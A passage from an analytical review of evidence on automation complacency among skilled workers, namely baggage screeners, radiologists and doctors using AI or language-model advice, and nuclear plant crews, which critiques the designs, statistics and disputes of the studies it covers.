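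Two years later, the same researchers reported a much worse result with a better aid. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners searched for bombs built into laptops and other electronic devices. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs. Screeners missed the other four 60% of the time when the devices were in separate trays, and 82% of the time when the devices were inside bags. The researchers attribute these misses to overreliance on the aid.

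The aid probably did not cause most of the misses in the trays, because these bombs were very hard to see. Screeners dismissed 42% of the alarms on bombs in trays even though a red frame showed them where to look. They found about 54% of all the bombs in trays, marked and unmarked. A group that saw the same trays without an aid found significantly fewer, and so missed more than 46%. If the four unmarked bombs were of average difficulty, the aid raised the miss rate for them by less than 14 percentage points. There was no unaided group for devices inside bags, so it is unknown how much of the 82% was due to the aid.

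The results for ordinary bombs were more reassuring. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the results of 99 screeners whose aid marked 75% of the bombs. The screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. Huegli and colleagues argue that people can't become complacent about an aid when only 48 of its 80 alarms are correct. So many false alarms are a good reason not to follow every alarm, but complacency also concerns what people do when the aid is silent, and more than 96% of the time when this aid was silent, there was no bomb. The screeners' detection of unmarked bombs is better evidence against complacency, though without an unaided group it can't rule out a moderate loss in detection.

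The aid did impair the search for knives. Some of its false alarms appeared on bags that had a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image. Screeners who saw these false alarms detected about 8 percentage points fewer of the knives than screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. The aid was not designed to find knives, so trusting it to do its job can't fully explain the loss. The red frame may have drawn attention away from the knife, or screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame.

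Students in a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan missed most of the knives when the aid marked the wrong place. The professionals' smaller loss might reflect their training, but they also had colour images, which make weapons easier to find, and their aid was designed to detect something other than knives. Testing both groups with the same misplaced marks would be more informative. In *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (June 2025), CASRA announced an eye-tracking study of screeners using aids that mark guns and knives, which could show whether screeners search less outside the marked areas.

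Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-authored all these screener studies. They use large samples of working professionals and realistic images, but other research groups have yet to test whether the findings depend on this group's methods.

### Fictional threats in live screening

Many airports already have a safe way to run something close to the field studies Thackray and Touchstone had in mind. *Threat image projection* inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image.

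Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The scores therefore measure something about detection at work, although even a rough ranking requires about 100 events per screener.

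These screeners had no automated explosives detection, so their results can't show automation complacency, but they do show what a manual condition could look like in live work. An airport could run the standard test on professionals doing their real jobs. It would project the same threats on machines with and without an aid, leave some unmarked on the aided machines, and compare how many the screeners found.

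The absolute scores would still be too optimistic. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their hit rate for fictional threats rose to around 90%. Some fictional threats are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners rated 34% as unrealistic, because of visual flaws or because the weapon was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), found visual flaws in only one image in six, and these had a small effect on detection. The system Buser and colleagues studied also records only hits and misses, so d′ can't be calculated from it, and screeners can improve their scores by pressing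 the button more often.

The rarity of real threats is a more basic problem. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study projected a fictional threat into 2.9% of images, partly to offset the effect of rarity on detection. Projection helps to keep screeners alert, so results obtained with it don't measure how well they would monitor after years of seeing only harmless bags.

Covert tests are more realistic, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose an airport ran 1,184 tests, half of them at machines with an aid that missed a fifth of the items. The aid would then fail in only about 118 tests. Comparing these with the 592 tests at machines without an aid would probably reveal a 12-point drop in detection, but could easily miss a 5-point one.

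## Radiologists and other doctors given wrong computer advice

Reading mammograms is much like screening baggage, but the targets are even rarer. In a screening programme, readers look at breast X-rays from thousands of women without symptoms and decide which women to *recall* for further tests. Software can help by marking areas that might be cancer. A reader who makes an omission error can send a woman with cancer home, and one who makes a commission error can recall a woman who is well.

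Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found a large drop in detection almost by accident. They wanted to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the aid has also missed, but a British trial of one such aid had produced too few examples. They therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers on which the aid had failed. The aid had put no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11.

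Twenty readers who could see the aid's marks recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. In the earlier trial, readers with the aid had recalled 76%. The new cases might have been harder, so the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the aid.

| Type of case | Correct decisions without the aid | Correct decisions with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
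| Cancer, unmarked | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, marked | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, unmarked | 88% | 94% |

The gap is 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and 13 for those marked in the wrong place, both statistically significant. All the readers worked in breast screening, though many were trained radiographers or breast clinicians rather than radiologists.

The two groups contained different people and were not randomly assigned, because the second study was an afterthought. The group with the aid included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so lower qualifications don't explain its worse results. But the rest of the table suggests that the groups differed in more than their response to the aid's failures. Readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the aid should have helped, although that difference could be due to chance. They also cleared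 more of the normal cases and were generally less willing to recall anyone.

The measure d′ from the baggage studies allows for this reluctance. For unmarked cases, the percentages imply a d′ of about 1.07 without the aid and 0.75 with it, so readers with the aid were worse at telling these cancers from normal cases. For cases with marks in the wrong place, d′ was almost the same, at about 1.54 without the aid and 1.48 with it. Most of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the general reluctance to recall, which could be due to the aid or to who happened to be in each group.

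Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images, judging by the opinions of experienced readers who knew where to look. Excluding these six narrows the gap for unmarked cancers only slightly, to 21 percentage points (54% and 33%).

The readers had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All 20 had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers that the aid would do worse. Four of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial, because there were fewer distracting ones.

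Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which an aid's failure to mark an abnormality could cause a miss. A reader may stop searching an unmarked image too early, which is complacency in the ordinary sense. Or a reader may see the abnormality, hesitate, and take the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. That is closer to automation bias, and it goes beyond the aid's intended purpose, which was only to point out things a reader might overlook.

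### The same readers with and without an aid

In the earlier trial, each of the 50 readers saw the same 180 cases with and without the aid, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. On average, the aid made no significant difference to how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they cleared. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the readers' paper forms to see which areas of each image they had marked, and found changes in opposite directions that did not show up in the average.

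The analysis covered 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. When the aid correctly marked a cancerous area, readers were about 2 percentage points more likely to judge it suspicious than they were without the aid. When the aid missed a cancerous area, they were 3.7 points less likely to do so. When it wrongly marked a harmless area, they were 4.9 points more likely to judge that area suspicious.

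For single areas of an image, the evidence that false marks cause errors is at least as strong as the evidence that missing marks do. The evidence that false marks changed decisions about patients is much weaker. Readers recalled women with cancer because of the wrong area 196 times with the aid and 196 times without it. In the 2004 studies, readers with the aid cleared more of the falsely marked normal cases than those without it.

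The 3.7-point loss is far smaller than the 25-point loss in the 2004 study. One figure concerns areas and the other whole cases, so they don't measure quite the same thing, and the trial's cases were probably easier. The trial's readers were also new to the aid, whereas the 2004 readers had learned from the trial that an unmarked image was usually normal. That would fit Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring gets worse with experience of a reliable system, but the two studies differ in too many ways to single out experience as the cause.

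Alberdi and colleagues object to calling this dependence complacency, which they consider "an unfortunate term". The aid marked most normal images, so the absence of a mark was more informative than its presence. Readers with many images to get through might sensibly treat an unmarked area as less likely to be cancer. This is a fair argument about whether readers deserve blame, but it doesn't change how much detection fell.

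An experiment with modern AI found a much larger loss in experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested 10 readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

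This is the standard comparison in skilled professionals, and the 32-point loss is not much smaller than the 38 points among Skitka's students. However, all the readers saw the cases without the AI first. Remembering the cases should have helped them in the second round, but they may also have become more reluctant to call patients back. They cleared more of the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked (39%, up from 21%), which is some sign of that reluctance.

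The AI's scores may also explain why readers cleared more of these cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, shows a normal mammogram with three AI marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. A low score next to a mark may reassure a reader more than having no mark or score.

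The experimenters also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that the readers' visual search had contracted and that this explains the cancers they missed. But the difference is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which seems too small to explain such a large loss. Readers may instead have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that they sometimes do this without an aid too.

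### What experience protects against

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI system. There was no such system, and the experimenters had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility (*Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

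| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Experience particularly helped radiologists resist suggestions that were too high. On the experimenters' measure of how far radiologists followed these suggestions, the inexperienced averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

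The experiment had no condition without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The difference between the two columns therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if the very experienced group would have rated 70% correctly unaided, right suggestions added about 12 points and wrong ones took away about 25. Any group of radiologists would be very unlikely to manage only 20% unaided, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly did harm, but the experiment can't measure how much. A wrong category is a milder error than a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same follow-up.

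*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did include an unaided condition. Nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The false marks apparently didn't influence them, though 30 readings by a few people can't rule out a modest effect.

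Taib's readers were also very experienced, but they still missed many more cancers when the AI missed them. Experience may therefore protect doctors better against false marks than against false reassurance. Air traffic controllers also coped well with false alerts but missed a conflict that their aid had not flagged. To test this in radiology, an experimenter would have to give beginners and experts the same unmarked cancers, with and without the aid.

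AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, led by the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane, on whether it helps to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 36% of the altered cases. When they made their own judgement first, they still changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 34%. Pesapane's commentary recommends judging first to protect against the AI's influence, but the order made hardly any difference in this experiment.

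The most experienced radiologists followed 30% of the altered ratings they saw first, and the least experienced followed 42%, but there were only two people at each level. Adding heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI halved the overall rate to 18%. That may overstate the benefit, since the radiologists were by then reading the same images for the third time.

Doctors may defer to other doctors as well as to computers. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the first opinion came from either an AI or a person. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The second readers were evidently more sceptical of the AI than of a colleague. So an experiment that compares wrong AI advice only with no advice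 can't show that doctors trust AI too much relative to other sources.

### Advice from language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis with reasons, not just a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

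Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

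These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, accuracy for the first-choice diagnosis must have been about 29 points lower on the three with errors. But the control group had good advice rather than none, so the trial has the same limitation as Dratsch's experiment. The difference between the groups includes any errors that doctors would have made without advice but that good advice would have prevented.

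*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial with 50 American doctors. Doctors with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without one 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. These doctors lost far more by not using good advice than they could have lost by following bad advice. The doctors without a model also scored about the same as Qazi's doctors with flawed advice. This shows why such trials need a group without AI, but not that the flawed advice was harmless, because the two trials used different doctors and probably different cases.

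How readily doctors follow wrong advice also varies a lot between studies. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. Its discussion contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images. The dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. They were specialists judging something they could see for themselves, and baggage screeners and controllers also coped best with false alarms in that situation.

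### Doctors on a task designed for the public

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this more directly by giving doctors a task they had already given to anonymous internet users. Each participant decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A label described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The label was meaningless, and participants could in principle learn this because they saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

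In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The 105 doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest. The internet users had shown the same pattern in both experiments.

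The task removed most of what makes a doctor an expert, so this result answers the objection about students less well than it seems to. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no clinical knowledge of it, and they had no patient histories or test results to compare with the label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable given so little information.

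The evidence against the label was also weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, a typical doctor saw about 27 treated patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other. In samples that small, the two recovery rates will differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. A doctor who believed the label at the start could reasonably still half believe it at the end. The high ratings for the useless drug are harder to excuse, since untreated patients recovered just as often. But doctors could have made that mistake without any AI label, so it isn't clearly automation bias.

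The results therefore show that a medical degree gives little protection against wrong computer advice on a task where medical knowledge is useless. Critics of research on students could accept this and still expect doctors to do better with real patients.

### Missing an error and losing a skill

Discussions of medical AI often combine complacency with the separate worry that doctors who use an aid for years will lose the ability to work without it. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, for example, describes automation bias as the risk that clinicians will rely too much on AI and become less vigilant when they no longer have it.

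Complacency and loss of skill need different tests. Complacency appears while the aid is on, but loss of skill is a drop in what a doctor can do unaided, so it would appear when the aid is off. A doctor could have either problem without the other. One who has lost the skill may watch the aid closely and still be unable to recognise its mistakes, while a highly skilled doctor may not check its advice.

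Loss of skill can't explain the results for Taib's readers, because they had detected 71% of the same cancers unaided six weeks earlier. It probably doesn't explain the 2004 results either, since those readers had used the aid only in a trial. In the long run, though, loss of skill could make complacency look smaller than it is. For example, a radiologist might detect 70% of difficult cancers unaided but 40% when the AI misses them, a loss of 30 points. If ten years with the AI reduced unaided detection to 50%, the measured loss would be only 10 points, even though the radiologist still detected 40% of the cancers the AI missed.

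In some fields, the evidence that doctors lose skill is weaker than the warnings suggest. In emergency medicine, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, the warnings about trainees come partly from opinion pieces and surveys. To measure any loss of skill, researchers would have to test doctors unaided before and after long use of an aid, and compare them with a group that didn't use one.

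### Test sets full of cancers

Fewer than one in 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. In the test sets that Alberdi, Taib and Pesapane used, at least half the cases were cancers. Experimenters *enrich* test sets in this way to have enough cancers to count.

Suppose a reader sees 5,000 mammograms a year, including 30 with cancer, and the AI misses one cancer in five. The reader will then encounter six of the AI's misses a year. Taib's readers encountered 14 in 60 cases, nearly 200 times the rate per case.

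Enrichment also makes it riskier to trust an unmarked image. Suppose the same AI leaves half of all normal images unmarked. Among 1,000 women in a screening programme, about 500 will have unmarked images, and only about one of them will have cancer. In a test set of 30 cancers and 30 normal cases, 21 images will be unmarked, and six of those will be cancers. Treating an unmarked image as normal would therefore be wrong about once in 400 times at work and more than once in four times in the test. A reader who brings this habit from work into the test will look far more careless than they are.

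On the other hand, readers may search harder in a test because they expect to find cancer. Taib's readers, working unaided, would have recalled 79% of the normal cases that the AI wrongly marked. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German screening programme with a recall rate of only about 4%, though Taib's cases were unusually difficult. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a study in which mammogram readers' accuracy on a test set correlated only weakly with their accuracy at work.

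None of this accounts for the gap between readers with and without an aid, because both saw the same cases, but it does make the size of the gap at work hard to predict. *The message matters* suggests that the effect doesn't depend on cancers being common. Its participants searched mammograms in which cancers were rare, and they were more likely to miss a cancer when the computer gave no warning or advised against recall. The effect was stronger when the computer gave a verdict on every image than when it commented on only some.

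The evidence from live screening mostly concerns the overall result. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of the older aids that covered 271 American radiologists and more than 300,000 patients. The aids brought no benefit, and detection was significantly lower with them. One would expect this if real readers became complacent. But the study was retrospective, so differences between the clinics or the patients could have contributed, and it didn't isolate the cancers that the aids had left unmarked.

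Programmes with modern AI have had better results. Detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the German programme and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark. As with the controllers' conflict aid, a system can improve overall detection while people become worse at catching what it misses. These programmes also used AI to reduce human readers' workload, so the results don't show how well any one reader monitored the AI. Detection rates also exclude cancers that both the AI and the readers miss, which are found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

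*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial, in live care, of a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments and found none. A computer program did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. If its mistakes were rare, even a doctor who accepted all of them would have written much the same notes as everyone else.

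## Nuclear plant operators and the dispute over a missing effect

Most of the experiments on screeners and doctors compared people who had an aid with people who had none, but automation also varies by degree. A hospital computer might point out an abnormal symptom, combine several symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. The *degree of automation* is higher when the machine does more of these steps and leaves less of each one to people.

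Christopher Wickens and his colleagues predict that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. They attribute the worse performance to people losing track of a task when they do less of it. The sharpest dispute over whether the effect exists outside the laboratory concerns an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, who work in crews.

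### The evidence for the lumberjack effect

The main support is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014. The participants were students in 14 of the experiments, Air Force personnel who were new to the task in one, and people with relevant expertise, including pilots and air traffic controllers, in the other three.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her co-authors worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

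| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results fit the prediction, but they show only how consistently the experiments differed in the predicted direction, not how much worse people performed. The result for breakdowns is also weaker than its p-value of 0.03 suggests, because that value comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.06.

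The meta-analysis offers almost no evidence about skilled workers during breakdowns. Only two of its nine experiments on breakdowns tested anyone other than students, and both contributed a correlation of zero. One tested Air Force personnel. The other, by Metzger and Parasuraman, tested controllers, who detected a conflict better without an aid than with one that missed it. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so it is only weak evidence of complacency. Onnasch and her co-authors reported that expertise did not alter the overall pattern, but two experiments are too few to establish that for breakdowns.

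The meta-analysis also left out some relevant evidence from pilots. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, wrong advice did more harm when the display gave pilots instructions than when it only showed where the ice was. The lumberjack effect predicts this, but the meta-analysis recorded only the study's results for correct advice.

The breakdown row doesn't measure complacency directly either. It covers cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. Someone may do that badly because they are out of practice or have lost track of the task, even if they noticed the breakdown at once. Omission and commission errors are closer measures of complacency, but the meta-analysis counted them as signs of poor situation awareness.

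Onnasch and her co-authors found the greatest harm when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Designers might reasonably take this as a reason to leave decisions to people, but the figure appears to be the average of only two experiments, both with students and both from Manzey's group in Berlin.

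### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The data apparently date from 2002. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides, describes what seems to be the same experiment, run that year at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

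Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through the written instructions for running a plant. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation, and each condition had its own version of the scenario.

Every scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. Over about half an hour, the crew or the automation opened and closed 16 small pilot valves, one of which failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to isolate the stuck one.

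A disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, then required the plant to use its relief system. If the crew had not closed the block valve, the reactor could lose coolant and cool too fast. The reactor later shut down automatically, which opened the relief system again and gave the crew another chance to deal with the valve.

The degree of automation made no significant difference to the crews' response times, task performance or workload ratings. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction. But the operators reported that cooperation with the automation got worse as its degree increased, and that they had more trouble staying involved in the task.

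The awareness result depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters scored how often the operators agreed with experts. According to the slides, the degree of automation explained 30% of the variation in these scores. Calculating that percentage from the test statistic printed next to it gives about 11%, although the same calculation reproduces the effect sizes given for the operators' two sets of ratings.

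In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether laboratory data were suitable for design decisions about complex work. In their 2020 paper, they concluded that practitioners should be cautious about extending the lumberjack predictions from simple tasks to complex ones, and made the stronger claim that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

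### Whether the automation failed

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is short for degree of automation). One was that the test involved a failed valve rather than failed automation. In a proper test, they argued, the procedure system would have disappeared, suggested a wrong step or failed to report the state of the relief system. If a system helps people manage faults and keeps working, more of it might well help them manage a stuck valve better.

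This objection is decisive if the question is complacency. The procedure system never showed a valve as closed when it was open. It stopped when it could not continue, which presumably alerted the crews to a problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether licensed operators would notice a mistake that the automation did not reveal.

The objection is less convincing if the question is whether people can take over from automation, because the crews did have to handle manually a situation that the procedure system could not. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, argue that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as an automation failure, whatever caused it. A crew that has relied on a system for half an hour may be equally unprepared whether a valve or a program caused the system to stop.

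Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness questionnaire. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and they need to know whether it is open to spot a fault. Crews also answered the questionnaire at the end of the scenario, when they had already seen which readings mattered. The experimenters chose it partly because stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, which is a good practical reason. But the higher scores don't show that crews were more aware of the plant's state when the valve stuck.

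Another objection was that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails, so a full test has to measure both. The objection matters much less for complacency, where the relevant comparison is between people whose automation has failed and people working by hand.

The operators' own reports are the only result that clearly supports the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought the experimenters had given the reports too little weight. The operators might have felt less involved because they were, or because the system was new to them. Their reports are a good reason to look for a problem, but they can't show that performance suffered.

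In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their complaint about double standards was fair, because the 2014 meta-analysis had also accepted indirect signs of situation awareness, including people's errors. But weaknesses in the student evidence don't make the nuclear experiment a better test.

Another problem is that each crew met a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, so the fault could hardly have surprised them after the first. The experimenters have since pointed out that many crews did not find the block-valve solution, or were slow to apply it, even in later scenarios, so the task is unlikely to have become too easy to reveal a difference. But this doesn't show how the crews would have reacted to a failure they had no reason to expect.

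A small change would turn the scenario into the standard test for complacency. The procedure system could report that all the valves had closed while the main display still showed one open. Crews working by hand would check the same valves on the same display, and the experimenters would compare how many crews in each condition noticed the open valve before the disturbance. Testing the lumberjack effect would also require at least two degrees of automation and a measure of crew performance when the system was right.

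### How little eight crews can show

The remaining objection was that eight crews may be too few. When an experiment finds no significant difference, the useful question is how large a difference it could have missed. If the same crews work both by hand and with automation, the 95% confidence interval for the average change in their response time is:

average change ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of crews, s is the standard deviation of the change from crew to crew, and t is a multiplier that is about 2.36 for eight crews. Suppose the crews are equally fast on average in the two conditions and s is 60 seconds. The margin is then 2.36 × 60 / √8, or about 50 seconds. The result would be consistent with automation making crews 50 seconds slower, 50 seconds faster or anything in between. Using the data from all four conditions to estimate s would reduce the margin only to about 44 seconds.

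The 60-second figure is invented, but the experimenters reported substantial variation in whether and when crews found the solution. Reducing the margin to 15 seconds in this example would require 64 crews, or 192 licensed operators.

The uncertainty is even greater if each crew meets a single hidden failure and either notices it or doesn't. Suppose eight crews work by hand, another eight use automation, and six crews in each group notice the failure. The observed difference is zero, but the true difference could plausibly be almost 40 percentage points in either direction. That range includes the 15-point loss among pilots on the students' task and the 32-point loss among Taib's mammogram readers.

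Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that their original test of response times and task performance might have been weak. In *The Harder They Fall* they added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). They calculated a power of 94%, meaning the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of some assumed size. This makes a large effect on those two measures less likely, but without knowing the assumed size we can't tell whether a moderate one is also unlikely. We could tell from confidence intervals in seconds and in points on the performance scale. More data also can't fix the problem that the automation made no mistakes.

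Low statistical power can't explain the significant improvement in situation awareness, so that finding depends on whether the questionnaire measured what it was meant to measure. The missing workload effect isn't typical of all realistic settings, since Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that rail operators reported less workload as automation increased.

### Other evidence from realistic settings

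The 2018 slides also describe an experiment at a French nuclear simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance after a failure, on awareness or on workload. This is limited evidence that the automation had no drawbacks, because the reported statistics imply only about six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so it is unclear how much the experiment adds to the evidence on skilled workers.

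In another Halden study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for episodes in which crews had lost track of events, found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. But the study looked for these episodes under high automation and did not compare how often they happen at different degrees of automation.

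Several small studies outside the nuclear industry instead found differences in the predicted direction, though none was statistically significant. In one, which had three people per condition, participants supervising simulated drones did worse with high automation (p = 0.07). In the experiment from the meta-analysis, the six Air Force personnel were slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = 0.16). These two results and the one for controllers are more persuasive together than separately, but the tasks were too different to support a combined estimate for skilled workers.

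Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the degree of automation means much in a real plant, where many automatic devices run at once. They reanalysed a 1998 experiment whose scenarios experts had classified as involving high or low automation. When they tried to reproduce the classification from records of which devices had been active and for how long, they could get almost any result by changing the formula. This is a good reason not to rank whole plants by how automated they are. It is less of a problem for a designer comparing two versions of one procedure system, as Jamieson and Skraaning did in their own experiment.

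### What counts as a failure

The dispute over the valve led to a more general argument about the failures that researchers stage. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that some definitions of automation failure are too narrow and others too broad, and uses three aviation events to show what the narrow ones leave out. Skraaning and Jamieson divide failures into several kinds:

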